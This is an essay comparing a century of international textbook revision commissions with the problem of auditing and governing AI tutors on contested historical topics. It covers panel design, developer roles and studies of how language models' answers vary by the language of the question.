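# What International Textbook Revision Teaches About AI Tutors on Contested Topics

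## Textbook revision and AI tutors

International textbook revision is organised cooperation between countries or communities to compare and change how their schoolbooks present each other and their shared past. Historians, teachers and officials read one another's books, mark the passages they consider false or hostile, and propose changes. Some groups then write new teaching material together. Most of the work concerns history, but some covers geography and civics. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, describes the practice as part of a typically European way of making peace, in which former enemies try to calm their relations with the past.

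Students now take many of the same questions to AI tutors, which are language models set up to teach, such as the study mode of a general chatbot or a system that a school buys. Some of these questions concern contested topics, on which nations, communities or scholars publicly disagree, such as who is to blame for a war or whose name for a sea belongs on the map. Textbook commissions have a century of experience with contested topics, much of it discouraging. How much that experience helps with AI tutors depends on how a tutor differs from a book.

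### From hostile passages to joint books

Campaigners called for textbook revision before governments did. According to EHNE's *What history books for Europe?*, it grew out of the peace movement of the late nineteenth century, particularly the first Universal Peace Congress, held in Paris in 1889. Teachers there and afterwards objected to books that taught children to despise neighbouring countries. The First World War gave their complaint official weight. The new League of Nations needed public support in its member states, and its supporters saw a role for schools in building it. Osborne (2016) explains in *Creating the "International Mind"* that they hoped to keep teaching national history, but in a more international spirit, with revised books and curricula and retrained teachers.

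On 29 July 1925 the League's International Committee on Intellectual Co-operation, a body of scholars, adopted a procedure that the Spanish lexicographer Julio Casares had proposed. If a member country's national committee of scholars objected to a passage in a foreign schoolbook, it could raise it with its counterpart in that country and, if necessary, appeal to the international committee. EHNE calls this an attempt at a binding system, which seems too strong. The committee's own rapporteur, de Reynold (1938), wrote in *Report on the Work of the Twentieth Plenary Session of the Committee* that the method left all initiative to the national committees, and admitted that it "did not produce any great results". But he saw the idea spreading by other routes, as the International Congress of Historical Sciences took it up and some states wrote clauses on textbooks into their agreements with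 each other.

Governments could make a broader commitment by signing the League of Nations' *Declaration Regarding the Teaching of History*, which opened for signature in Geneva on 2 October 1937. Its signatories agreed to three principles, each beginning "It is desirable that". Schoolbooks should give as much space as possible to the history of other nations and show how nations depend on one another. Governments should look for ways to put children on their guard against "unjust prejudices", especially through the choice of books. Each country should also have a committee of teachers, including history teachers, to study the problem and suggest solutions. The declaration needed two signatures to enter into force, and the League's certified copy carries those of Belgium and the Dominican Republic. According to Falk Pingel's UNESCO guidebook on textbook revision, produced by the Georg Eckert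 Institute, twenty-six states eventually signed.

The most powerful states stayed out. According to the guidebook, some did not want foreign experts to have a say in how their schools taught a subject that many people regarded as a national matter. Others said that a government had no right to interfere with teachers and authors, or no power to, because the choice of books lay elsewhere. Britain said it lacked the power. Viscount Cranborne told the House of Commons that the government was "in full sympathy with the intention" of the draft then in circulation but could not carry it out (Hansard, 1936). England had more than 300 semi-autonomous local education authorities, and neither they nor the Board of Education published textbooks. Cranborne said that following the procedure would have required the government to extend central control over schools. His objection looks overstated when applied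 to the 1937 text, which obliged a government to do little more than look for means and listen to a committee, though he was discussing an earlier version.

Textbook revision achieved little before the Second World War. Governments added some lessons about the League to their history curricula and, in Osborne's account, ignored the rest of its plans. Revision went furthest in northern Europe, where exchanges between the Nordic countries led to changes in textbooks. The guidebook concludes that consultations generally succeeded best between neighbours already on good terms. A French and German attempt in the 1930s to agree on war guilt, where agreement would have mattered most, failed. In July 1938 the League's committee was still asking countries to send in passages from foreign textbooks that they admired as "models of objectivity", on controversial subjects if possible.

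Textbook revision resumed in 1946 at the first General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Fuchs and Sammler's *Eight Decades of Textbook Collaboration for Mutual Understanding and Quality Education* lists the criteria that the delegates adopted for teaching materials, including balance, attention to different perspectives and the avoidance of nationalistic distortion. UNESCO could not censor books or compel governments, so its staff planned a code for states to use in examining their own books, and model agreements for examining each other's. In 1950, participants in a UNESCO seminar in Brussels concluded that professional groups, rather than officials, should do the work voluntarily and in person, and that textbook authors and editors should work with the scholars and teachers.

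Georg Eckert, a historian who trained teachers in the north German city of Braunschweig, was one of the people who brought proposals to Brussels. *Textbooks between Tradition and Innovation* (Fuchs and Sammler, 2016) records that he joined the Nazi party in 1937 under pressure from a headmaster, served as an army clerk in occupied Greece and went over to the Greek resistance in 1944. At Easter 1951, during an international conference of history teachers in Braunschweig, he founded the International Institute for the Improvement of Textbooks. By the end of the decade, the talks with German historians had extended to sixteen countries, including France, England, the United States, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Japan. A commission with Poland, across the Iron Curtain, followed in 1972. In 1975, the year after Eckert died, the parliament of Lower Saxony gave the institute its own legal basis and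 named it after him. The Georg Eckert Institute has belonged since 2011 to the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded German research institutes, and has advised on textbook disputes well beyond Europe.

For most of this period, successful talks ended in published recommendations to textbook authors, which were usually not legally binding. Critics thought the wording too abstract and too weak to change much in schools. Some academic historians objected on principle to making history serve international understanding. In 1967 the historian Otto-Ernst Schüddekopf answered the first complaint by pointing out that governments that backed such agreements had at least committed themselves morally. This is a modest defence, because a moral commitment does not by itself change a textbook.

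From the 1990s, commissions increasingly wrote the chapters themselves. French and German authors produced *Histoire/Geschichte* between 2006 and 2011, Polish and German authors produced the series *Europa – Unsere Geschichte* between 2016 and 2020, and historians from south-eastern Europe produced shared teaching materials in 2005. A joint book avoids one weakness of recommendations, because nobody has to persuade a publisher to follow them, but teachers still have to be persuaded to use it. EHNE reports that the books written for Europe as a whole have had only limited use in class, mainly because teachers in different countries need different things from them.

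### What students use, and how an answer comes about

AI tutors have had no such trouble finding users. The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test, found that about 84% of US high school students used generative AI for homework in 2025, according to Brief AI's *College Board* (2026). A survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, gave a lower figure of 70% for teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to O'Neill's *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork* (2026), 63% said they used it simply to get answers and 35% to fix or improve their own answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published research by ThinkYoung in which 79% of students used AI for assignments but only 47% had ever been shown how, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) notes that the company gave no sample size. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed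 1,003 American university students; most reported using AI to learn, and many said they were mostly self-taught in it. None of these figures separates questions about disputed borders from algebra problems, so they give only an upper limit on how many students encounter contested topics through AI.

Governments have also begun to bring AI into schools nationally. Estonia started its AI Leap programme for upper-secondary pupils in the 2025–26 school year. El Salvador has agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to bring the chatbot Grok into its public schools. South Korea introduced AI-based digital textbooks for mathematics, English and computing into classrooms in March 2025, but its parliament revoked their official textbook status that August.

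The answer that appears on a student's screen has no author in the ordinary sense. A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small choices:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

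Providers usually leave some chance in the choice of tokens, which makes the prose less stiff but also means that a model can give different answers from the same context (all the text it has when it begins). Suppose thirty pupils ask a tutor, in identical words, who was responsible for the First World War, and every answer begins "The main responsibility lay with". If the model then gives "Germany" a probability of 60%, an invented figure, and spreads the rest over Austria-Hungary, Russia and other candidates, about eighteen pupils will read that it was Germany and about twelve will read something else. The answers can diverge further from there, because the model computes every later sentence from the words already written.

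Five things shape those probabilities. The first is the training data, the enormous body of text from which the developers set the model's internal numbers. Nobody balances that text by country. Korean writers call the water between Korea and Japan the East Sea, Japanese writers call it the Sea of Japan, and English-language writing has its own habits, so the language of a question can influence the answer before anyone decides how the model should treat the topic. The provider then trains the model further, using sample answers that its staff and contractors write or rate, to make answers of the approved kind more probable. This stage adds the company's view of how to treat a controversy, which may be to survey opinions briefly, state the evidence firmly or politely refuse to answer.

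The remaining influences reach the model through its context. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a provider or school gives the model before a student types anything. It might set the age group, tell the model to ask questions before giving answers, or specify how to treat a named topic. Students normally do not see it. With retrieval, the model looks up passages in a chosen collection, such as a ministry's approved textbooks, and bases its answer on them, though it can still paraphrase them badly or mix them with what it learned in training. The student's own wording also affects the answer. "Why did Germany start the war?" assumes that Germany started it, while "Did Germany start the war?" leaves that open. A tutor that accepts the assumption will explain Germany's reasons instead of examining whether Germany started the war. Earlier messages in the conversation and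 anything the system has stored about the student can influence the answer in the same way.

A ministry that buys an AI tutor can usually write the system prompt and choose which documents the tutor can retrieve, but it cannot see the training data and has little say over the provider's later training.

### A book and a tutor compared

Textbook commissions relied on properties of a printed book that nobody needed to spell out, because every book had them.

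| | School textbook | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Identical for a whole class, and next year too | Varies with the student, the phrasing, the language and the day |
| Readers | Pupils, teachers, parents and foreign historians can all read the same page | One student reads the answer, unless the school or provider keeps a record |
| Approval | In many countries an authority reads the text before schools use it | Nobody can read the answers in advance; testers can only sample them |
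| Change | A new edition, often years later | The provider can change the behaviour for every user overnight |
| Agenda | The author picks the topics and the order | The student picks the topic and can keep asking |

These contrasts are slightly overstated. Teachers add to textbooks, skip chapters and contradict them, so the account pupils received was never quite as uniform as the text a commission had read. A panel can also audit a tutor by systematically testing its answers to a fixed set of questions while varying the language, wording or user. An audit of a few thousand answers gives a reasonable estimate of how the tutor handles those questions that week, but no assurance about how it will handle new questions or behave after the next update.

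AI tutors have some advantages over textbooks. A wrong date in a printed book could stay in classrooms until schools bought a new edition, whereas a provider can try to correct a tutor's mistake everywhere within a day. A pupil who doubts the official account can also ask a tutor why other people believe something else, which few books of the 1930s would have told them. But a government could use the speed of correction to change the account of a war, and a company could use it to avoid controversy in a large market.

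Cranborne did not sign because no single office controlled Britain's textbooks, so Britain could not promise better ones. With AI tutors, by contrast, a few companies have that kind of control over what students in dozens of countries read, but none of them is a state that could sign a declaration. A commission of the old type would have to decide whether to address ministries, which can set a system prompt, or providers, which train the underlying model.

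The work follows much the same order whether a panel addresses textbooks or AI tutors. Someone has to appoint the members and say what they may decide. The members then compare what the existing material tells students, by reading books or running an audit, and separate errors that evidence can settle from disputes that it cannot. They then draft either a single account that every side accepts or several accounts side by side, and let each country adapt the draft to its own schools without changing the facts and wording they have agreed to keep. Publishers, teachers or engineers have to put the result into use. The panel has to keep it in use when a government changes or a provider replaces its model, and someone has to find out whether students understood the dispute any better as a result.

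## Choosing the panel and its mandate

In 1937 officials, professors and history teachers from Poland and Nazi Germany discussed their countries' schoolbooks. The Polish side had asked for the talks and appealed to the League's declaration on the teaching of history, but nothing came of them. Czechowska (2014), in *Klucz do sukcesu dwustronnych komisji podręcznikowych* ("The Key to the Success of Bilateral Textbook Commissions"), blames the German participants' negative attitude and both sides' far-reaching demands. In 1972 West German and Polish scholars began a commission that still meets. By then both the politics and the way of choosing members had changed.

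### How the German-Polish commission began

Enno Meyer, a grammar school teacher in Oldenburg, revived the idea after the war. He had served on the Eastern Front and afterwards took up Polish history. He and Polish scholars living in exile drew up theses on how textbooks in both countries should treat their shared past, and Eckert's institute published them in 1956. *The German-Polish Textbook Commission*, an article on the Porta Polonica website about Poles in Germany, puts the number of theses at 46, while Czechowska puts it at 47. Meyer warned German authors against glorifying the Teutonic Order, the crusading knights who ruled medieval Prussia, and pointed out that Germans overlooked what their occupation had done to the Poles. West Germany and Poland had no diplomatic relations at the time, so official talks on the theses were impossible.

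West Germany recognised Poland's western border on the Oder and Neisse rivers in the Warsaw Treaty of 7 December 1970. That year Eckert, by then president of the German UNESCO commission, suggested a joint body to Eugenia Krassowska, who headed the Polish commission. Historians and geographers from the two countries first met in Warsaw from 22 to 26 February 1972 and agreed on fourteen recommendations. They added three more in Braunschweig in April.

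The two UNESCO commissions signed an agreement on the permanent body on 17 October 1972 (reprinted in Fuchs and Sammler). The commissions, not the education ministries, would choose the experts. The experts would meet twice a year, alternately in each country, and could set up subcommittees and consult textbook producers. They would report regularly on their progress, especially on whether anyone was following their recommendations. Publishers from both countries were to cooperate, and the experts would try to discuss how a new book presented the other country before the book was printed. The UNESCO commissions promised to inform their governments and seek their support, but the agreement placed no obligations on ministries, publishers or teachers.

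### Members, meetings and money

An executive committee runs the German-Polish commission, with one chair from each country. The Georg Eckert Institute's *The Joint German-Polish Textbook Commission* lists thirteen members on each side. Most are university historians and geographers, and two in each delegation teach in schools. The committee now meets once a year. Larger conferences on single topics began in 1977, with three or four a year at first, one or two a year in the 1980s, and one every two or three years from the mid-1990s. Members also review each other's history and geography books every two years. The commission's best-known results are the recommendations of 1976 and the joint history textbook.

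The executive committee had no teachers from the working group until 2020, forty-eight years after the commission's first meeting, when it co-opted four of them. The commission had set up this German-Polish group in 2018, partly for advice on using the joint textbook in class and partly because teachers had asked to help write material. The commission now also makes digital teaching modules with teachers, according to EFREC's *German-Polish Textbook Commission*, a page of the institute's forum for reconciliation through history teaching.

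The two delegations are formally equal, with the same number of seats, a chair each and turns as host, but they have never had equal support. The Georg Eckert Institute has organised the German side's work since 1972, and the institute's *International Textbook Cooperation* places the commission within Germany's foreign cultural and education policy. The German Foreign Office helped to pay for a public event in 2008. On the Polish side, each new chair decides which institution the commission should belong to.

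For the first two decades, the Polish delegates also had less freedom than the West Germans. The Polish state officially delegated its members, whereas the West Germans chose to take part. Until 1990, Poland's official line blamed the Germans for the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn, which the Soviet secret police had carried out in 1940. According to Porta Polonica, the political climate at times forced scholars to set historical truth aside and look for compromises that the Communist authorities would accept. Equal numbers did not solve this problem, because a Polish historian who contradicted the government on Katyn risked far more than a German colleague who said the same.

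### Three ways to appoint a panel

Governments can appoint a panel's members or tolerate a panel of scholars chosen by someone else, as in the German-Polish case. Associations and individuals can also start work without asking permission. Czechowska compared the German-Polish commission with two that answered to education ministries, to see how far each had changed schoolbooks.

| | Polish-German | Polish-Lithuanian | Polish-Ukrainian |
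|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1972, national UNESCO commissions | 1992, education ministries | 1993, agreement between governments |
| Size | Executive committee of twenty | Five a side, then six plus secretaries from 2008 | Three to eight a side, usually five |
| Main work | Recommendations, conferences, teaching materials, reviews of books | Reviews of books, papers on disputed events, a list of what pupils should know about the other country | Almost only reviews of books until 2002, then papers as well |
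| Success, in Czechowska's judgement | Greatest | In between, but closer to the Ukrainian case | Least |

A commission that belongs to a ministry can influence official decisions directly. Ukraine's authorities withdrew one schoolbook that the Poles considered especially unfair, and Czechowska counts this as an important success for the Polish side. The same ministries could also halt the work through neglect. Both commissions stopped meeting for several years around 2000, officially because of school reforms. Władysław Serczyk, the longtime Polish chair of the Polish-Ukrainian commission, thought the real reason was that the ministries did not take the commission seriously. The Ukrainian ministry sent books for review late and changed its members, including the chair, too often. The Polish ministry failed to renew its members' appointments, which paralysed the commission.

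Scholars whom governments merely tolerate can set their own agenda more freely, but they can work only as long as the tolerance lasts. German and Czechoslovak historians began similar talks in 1967, had to stop after Soviet-led troops crushed the Prague Spring in August 1968, and did not resume until 1988. Such scholars also have no power to put their results into schools. Many West German states refused to give the German-Polish recommendations official force. Poland's education ministry declared them binding on authors but did little to enforce them.

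Groups that start on their own have the most freedom. In 1951 French and German teachers' unions formed a commission that kept its distance from UNESCO and from other Franco-German talks (Faure, 2011). Meyer could work with exiles, whom Poland's government would hardly have appointed. But sixteen years passed between the publication of Meyer's theses and the first official meeting, and for most of that time the theses could influence only people who already wanted to listen.

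Czechowska concludes that a commission's success depends on its ambition and way of working, each country's education policy, political support, public debate about its findings, social attitudes, and circumstances such as time, money and how settled a nation's identity is. On this view, government support matters but need not mean direct control over the scholars, since the German-Polish commission, which had no ministry above it, achieved the most. That is weak evidence, because the German-Polish commission was also twenty years older than the others and had a permanent institute behind it, while Lithuania and Ukraine were rewriting their national histories after the Soviet collapse. With three commissions and at least six factors, nobody can tell how much the form of appointment contributed.

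The Polish-Lithuanian commission allows a cleaner comparison, because the same panel, with the same mandate, got different results in the two countries. Lithuanian authors wanted good reviews from the commission and increasingly asked to see its opinions. Polish authors kept repeating errors it had already pointed out, and in 2011 its members spent much of their meeting looking for ways to stop this. The difference must lie with the authors, the publishers and the rules they worked under. A ministry that appoints a good panel for an AI tutor still has to make sure that someone is obliged, or at least eager, to follow its advice.

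### Experts and officials

Pingel's guidebook for the Georg Eckert Institute gives seemingly conflicting advice about involving governments. Political consultations may be wise before the research starts, because comparing schoolbooks can touch national interests. Pingel considers government representatives on the panel "an awkward problem", because free researchers do not have to follow ministry guidelines, while officials are less free to criticise their own books. Yet he also recommends including people from the education ministries from the start, because new material has to clear administrative hurdles that scholars do not know how to handle.

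Officials and scholars can work together if they have different jobs. Officials can help choose the topics, explain what the rules allow and later decide whether schools will use the result, but only scholars should decide its content. Trading one claim for another may be good negotiating in politics, but if historians dropped a massacre from one chapter in exchange for a concession about a border in another, pupils would get a worse book.

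The programme of the German-Polish Textbook Commission (2008) for 17 May 2008, the official start of the joint textbook project, followed this division. The executive committee met behind closed doors from nine until one, then opened its session to the press and representatives of both governments at two. According to Porta Polonica, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, had proposed the book in 2006, and a project group of academics and politicians followed his proposal. The group had a steering council and a separate council of experts, and the commission's members played the decisive part in the latter.

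### A panel for an AI tutor

If the education ministries of Poland and Lithuania bought the same AI tutor for their secondary schools, a pupil would eventually ask about the Home Army, the Polish underground force of the Second World War, which Lithuanians have accused of terrorising and murdering Lithuanian civilians. The existing Polish-Lithuanian commission could review a printed chapter on the subject, but the ministries would need a somewhat different panel for the tutor.

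Each country could send five historians, the usual size of a delegation in the ministry-run commissions, and two teachers. Universities or the national UNESCO commission should choose the historians, so that no ministry can pick only those who agree with it. The Lithuanian delegation should include at least one historian from Lithuania's Polish minority, and the Polish delegation at least one from Poland's Lithuanian minority, because pupils from both minorities would use the tutor too. A proposal should need at least four of the seven votes in each delegation. If a simple majority of all fourteen members were enough, a united delegation could pass a proposal by persuading one member of the other.

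Teachers should have full votes on the panel from the start. Pingel warns scholars not to impose their expertise on teachers by claiming that everything is equally important. The warning matters even more for an AI tutor, because its answer may be only a few paragraphs long, so someone has to judge what a fifteen-year-old doesn't need to know.

The 1972 agreement gave students no seats, but students choose what to ask an AI tutor. A few from each country could sit on the panel, collect their classmates' questions verbatim, and point out where an answer confused them. Without these students, the panel would have to guess what students ask and which answers confuse them, though they should not vote on what happened in 1944.

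Each ministry would send one official, who would have no vote on the history. Before work starts, the officials would agree on the topics, the age groups and the budget. Once the panel made its proposals, the ministries would have, say, three months to accept them or publish their reasons for refusing. Serczyk's experience suggests that members should serve fixed terms of several years, and that an appointment should continue until the ministry names a successor, so that the panel does not shut down because an official forgot to sign a letter.

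The panel's mandate can cover only what the ministries control. The panel would draft the part of the system prompt that covers the disputed topics and choose the documents the tutor can retrieve, but it could only request changes to the model's training.

### The developer's place

In 1972 each delegation represented a country whose schoolbooks the other could criticise, which gave both a reason to be fair. On an AI tutor panel, only the developer's product is under review, so the developer has no other member's product to criticise in return. The developer also knows things about the model that the other members cannot check. If its engineer says a change is impossible, they may be unable to tell whether it is impossible or only expensive.

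Bosnia and Herzegovina had a similar imbalance after its war of 1992–1995. Foreign organisations with the power to impose decisions set up textbook commissions, and local ministries nominated the Bosnian members. At first the Serb, Croat and Bosniak members agreed on little except resisting the foreigners, and the commissions managed only to remove openly hostile passages. After two or three years with largely the same membership, the members began to work together as specialists. If a developer sat on the panel as a full member, historians from both countries could easily unite against it in the same way and spend their meetings on complaints about the company.

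The 1972 agreement is a better model because it let textbook publishers take part in the work but not decide the recommendations. A developer could attend on the same terms. It would answer questions, run the tests the panel asks for, show the panel planned changes to the tutor before release, and report twice a year on which requests it had carried out. It would have no vote on the history and would not pay the panel's expenses. An independent engineer, perhaps from a university, should attend with the developer's staff and check what they tell the historians.

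A company will accept such terms only if it wants the contract, and a small country may not offer enough business to matter. The arrangement also fails when students use an ordinary chatbot at home, because the ministry isn't the buyer and has nothing to withhold. Like Meyer in 1956, the panel could then only publish its findings and hope that someone adopts them.

Contracts between governments and companies can also exclude neighbouring countries. El Salvador is the only government that is party to its agreement with xAI on Grok. An agreement of this kind does not by itself give Honduran historians any say in how the chatbot explains the short war between the two countries in 1969 to Salvadoran pupils. The textbook commissions have started to look at the technology. The programme of the German-Polish Textbook Commission (2025) for its October meeting in Krzyżowa, Poland, included a two-hour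 workshop on AI in history teaching for executive committee members and teachers. Learning to use such tools is a sensible start, but it does not give the commission a mandate to change the answers pupils get from them.

### One tutor in many countries

A developer that sells the same tutor in forty countries could receive requests from as many as 780 commissions if every pair of countries wanted its own (40 × 39 / 2). The real number would be far smaller because most pairs have no serious dispute over history, but many disputes involve more than two countries, and a country can be involved in several disputes at once.

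Between 1971 and 1974, UNESCO had researchers from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Europe test ways of analysing one another's schoolbooks. In recommendations reprinted by Fuchs and Sammler, the participants advised later projects to focus on particular periods or themes and narrow age groups rather than cover many topics or large areas. A panel for an AI tutor could likewise form a small group for each dispute, with delegations only from the communities involved. One standing office would keep the groups' requests consistent and deal with the developer. A neutral body could run this office. The Georg Eckert Institute, for example, has mediated since the 1990s in disputes to which Germany is not a party, such as those between Japan and Korea or between Israelis and Palestinians.

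Larger groups find it harder to agree if each delegation has a veto. Suppose each delegation independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given draft. Two delegations would both accept it 64% of the time, but five would all accept it only 33% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real delegations influence one another. Dropping the veto would make agreement easier, but an outvoted delegation could hardly defend the result at home.

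Somebody also has to decide which communities are party to a dispute. A government may refuse to join a panel with historians who represent a people whose claims it denies, and may see their inclusion as a political concession. If it stays away, the remaining members can still work as a private group, with the same freedom Meyer had and just as little power over schools.

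## Comparing what textbooks and AI tutors now say

Once a panel has members and a mandate, it has to find out what pupils are already learning. Textbook commissions have been able to use Pingel's guidebook for this since 1999. Fuchs and Sammler list editions in Serbian, Croatian, Arabic and Hebrew, among others, which suggests where it has been needed. Most of its steps also work for AI tutors. The main difference is that a commission can buy the textbooks it studies, while a panel on tutors has to generate the text by asking the tutors questions.

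### Comparing schoolbooks

The panel first chooses its books, and Pingel writes that the choice depends on the aim. Popular books show what most pupils read, and teachers and booksellers usually know which books are popular. Successive editions show how the treatment of a topic has changed. Pingel advises keeping teachers' guides separate because pupils have to understand their book without one, so a better paragraph in the guide does not correct a slanted one in the book.

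The panel then studies the rules that shaped the books. It asks how many hours the subject gets and at what age, who approves or selects books, and whether teachers can use other material or depend almost entirely on the textbook. Politicians sometimes prescribe an interpretation. France once had a legal provision recommending that schools also teach the "positive aspects" of colonialism, and withdrew it after historians protested. A textbook author would be the wrong person to blame for a passage written to follow such a provision.

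Next, reviewers record the length of each book and the space it gives to the topic, so that nobody compares a lavish three-volume series with a thin paperback as if both had the same room. Counts can reveal choices that the curriculum doesn't explain. Rafael Valls measured the European content of widely used Spanish history books that followed the same curriculum, and the differences showed how much freedom the authors had. But a book that spends most of its pages on national history is not necessarily nationalistic, and Pingel says someone has to read it closely to find out.

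The close reading starts with facts, because dates, place names and casualty figures are easier to check than explanations. Even these cause long discussions. Reviewers have to compare the terms each book uses, since one country's war of liberation may be the other's short "revolt" against a legitimate power. They also compare periods, because a book that begins a war with an invasion suggests different causes from one that begins it with an earlier treaty, even if every date in both is correct.

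The panel then examines the text's explanations, looking at which causes the author selects, whose point of view the text follows, and what it takes for granted. Grammar can help with this. Pingel notes that long textbook passages are often in the passive voice, and a sentence in which villages "were cleared" leaves out who cleared them. The panel analyses teaching method separately, checking whether the exercises have pupils weigh sources or memorise a conclusion. Historians are usually better at analysing the content, and teachers at analysing the teaching method. The panel can't learn what happens in class from either analysis.

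Two reviewers can easily read the same paragraph and reach opposite verdicts, especially if they come from the two countries concerned. Pingel therefore wants the methods fixed in a manual for all participants. Some research groups have several people judge the same text independently and compare results until they are satisfied that they understand the categories the same way. The categories also need to cover quality. Michael Tulley and Roger Fair criticised textbook checklists that made reviewers record only whether a feature was present. With such a checklist, a book could get credit for mentioning a minority in a sentence that insults it.

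### The same steps for an AI tutor

| Step | Schoolbook | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Books that schools use | Questions that pupils ask, put to the tutor that schools will use |
| Rules | Curriculum and approval | System prompt, documents for retrieval, the provider's policies |
| Space | Pages or lines on the topic | Share of answers that mention an event, victim or claimant |
| Facts | Dates, names and figures | The same, checked across many answers |
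| Terms and periods | Names for people, places and events | The same, noted before anyone translates the answer |
| Explanation | Causes, actors, point of view | The same, and whether the tutor accepts a loaded question |
| Teaching method | Exercises and sources | Whether the tutor asks questions, offers sources and mentions disagreement |

In the Polish-Lithuanian example, the panel would select a fixed set of the pupils' questions about the Home Army, write each one in Polish and Lithuanian, and ask native speakers to check that neither version sounds more accusing. It would then ask the tutor each question several times, each time in a new conversation, and keep every answer with the date, model version and system prompt. The panel could not change a question partway through, even a badly worded one, because the answers from before and after the change would not be comparable.

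Existing audits offer some designs to copy. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about disputes in the languages of the countries involved. For the Aegean islands, which Greece and Turkey dispute, it used three types of prompt, each in Greek and Turkish. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested four small models, trained mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English users, in those four languages on disputes such as Dokdo/Takeshima, the islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. Testing several models in several languages helps to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the model's origin, which matters because models tend to reflect their makers' politics.

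The panel should test the tutor with the same document collection it will search when pupils use it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a model searched state media articles before answering questions about territorial disputes. Its answers in different languages agreed less when it could search only articles from the country linked to the question's language than when it could search articles from all the countries in the dispute. A ministry that restricts its tutor to its own approved textbooks may therefore increase the differences the panel is trying to reduce, and testing the model without those textbooks would miss this.

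Coding, which means sorting the answers into agreed categories, is harder with two languages. Translating everything into English lets one person code all of it, but a translator may change the Polish name Wilno to Vilnius and so remove the term a reviewer wanted to see. The answer key can also favor one side. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) builds its questions from national curricula, and for Korean cases it takes the official terms for Dokdo and the East Sea from South Korea's foreign ministry. That is reasonable for a tutor that serves South Korean schools, but a Japanese historian on a joint panel would reject it.

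### Does the answer depend on the language?

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of this kind. It covers 21 inventions and discoveries for which people from more than one country have a documented claim. Italians, for example, credit the radio to Guglielmo Marconi, while Russians credit it to Alexander Popov. One of the 21, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), served as a control because its main claimants all belong to English-speaking countries, so the language of the question should make no difference. The team wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and versions that named two rivals, in both orders, which came to 1,380 prompts across twelve languages. In June 2026 they ran each prompt five times on eleven models from China, the United States and Europe, without a system prompt, and obtained 75,896 usable answers.

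Two language models from different developers coded the answers, and neither coded its own. The answering model treated the credit as openly disputed in 60.5% of answers, put one person forward but mentioned a rival or some disagreement in 34.9%, and gave a single name as settled fact in 4.6%. The 4.6% figure is more reliable than the 60.5% figure, because the coders agreed on 97% of answers when separating single-name answers from the rest, but on 79% when using all three categories. Most of their disagreements were over whether an answer gave "a main name and a rival" or treated the credit as "openly disputed". They agreed on which people an answer had named in 98.4% of decisions. No human coded a sample, and Guey and colleagues consider doing so the most important next step.

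The language of the question made a large difference to some claimants and none to others.

| Claimant | Own language | Share of answers naming the claimant in that language | Share in the other eleven | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
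| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Bell (telephone) | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

"Own language" means the main language of the country that supports the claim, whatever the inventor spoke. Popov's gap of 37 points is the largest in the audit. On average, asking in a claimant's own language raised the chance of a mention by 6.3 points, after allowing for answer length and other factors. The control's three claimants also gained two to four points in English, so a panel shouldn't make much of gaps that small. Guey and colleagues conclude that models mention the powerful in every language and the less powerful only in their own. Popov and Bi Sheng fit this pattern well. The Romanian physiologist Nicolae Paulescu doesn't, because models left him out about as often in Romanian as in other languages, and on insulin they gave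 one name as settled fact more often than on any other topic (23.6% of answers).

The team suspects that the difference comes from the wider body of text in each language, but they could not examine the training data. Longer answers do not explain it, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter, and neither does the length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language. The team also could not tell whether the language of the question or the answer mattered, because the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. A panel could test this by asking in Polish for an answer in Lithuanian.

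The models gave a single name as settled in 11.2% of answers to the open question, but in only 3.1% when the question named two rivals. This is a problem for teaching, because pupils who have never heard of Popov can't ask about him. The rate also varied by model, from 0.7% for GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, to 11.5% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Guey and colleagues attribute some of this variation to certain models giving short answers, but their figures give that limited support. The second-worst model, Qwen3.6 Plus, wrote some of the longest answers, while GPT-5.3, one of the briefest, gave a single name only 3.2% of the time.

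AI models can answer questions about national history differently depending on the language. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) scored how closely the usual answer in each language matched the overall consensus across models and languages. Answers in all the languages nearly agreed on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. On the population of Transylvania, a region that Hungary and Romania have both claimed, the Hungarian score fell to 0.38, where 1 would mean full agreement. The consensus is only what most models said in most languages, so an answer with a low score is an outlier but not necessarily wrong.

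Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked for numbers, which made it easier to check which answers were wrong. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish ones from a research database of armed conflicts. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. Its death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model also more often denied that the strike had happened or described another event. Asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it frequently reported 13 dead Turks in a cave, a reference to captives killed by the Kurdish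 PKK in 2021. Counting such evasive answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50%.

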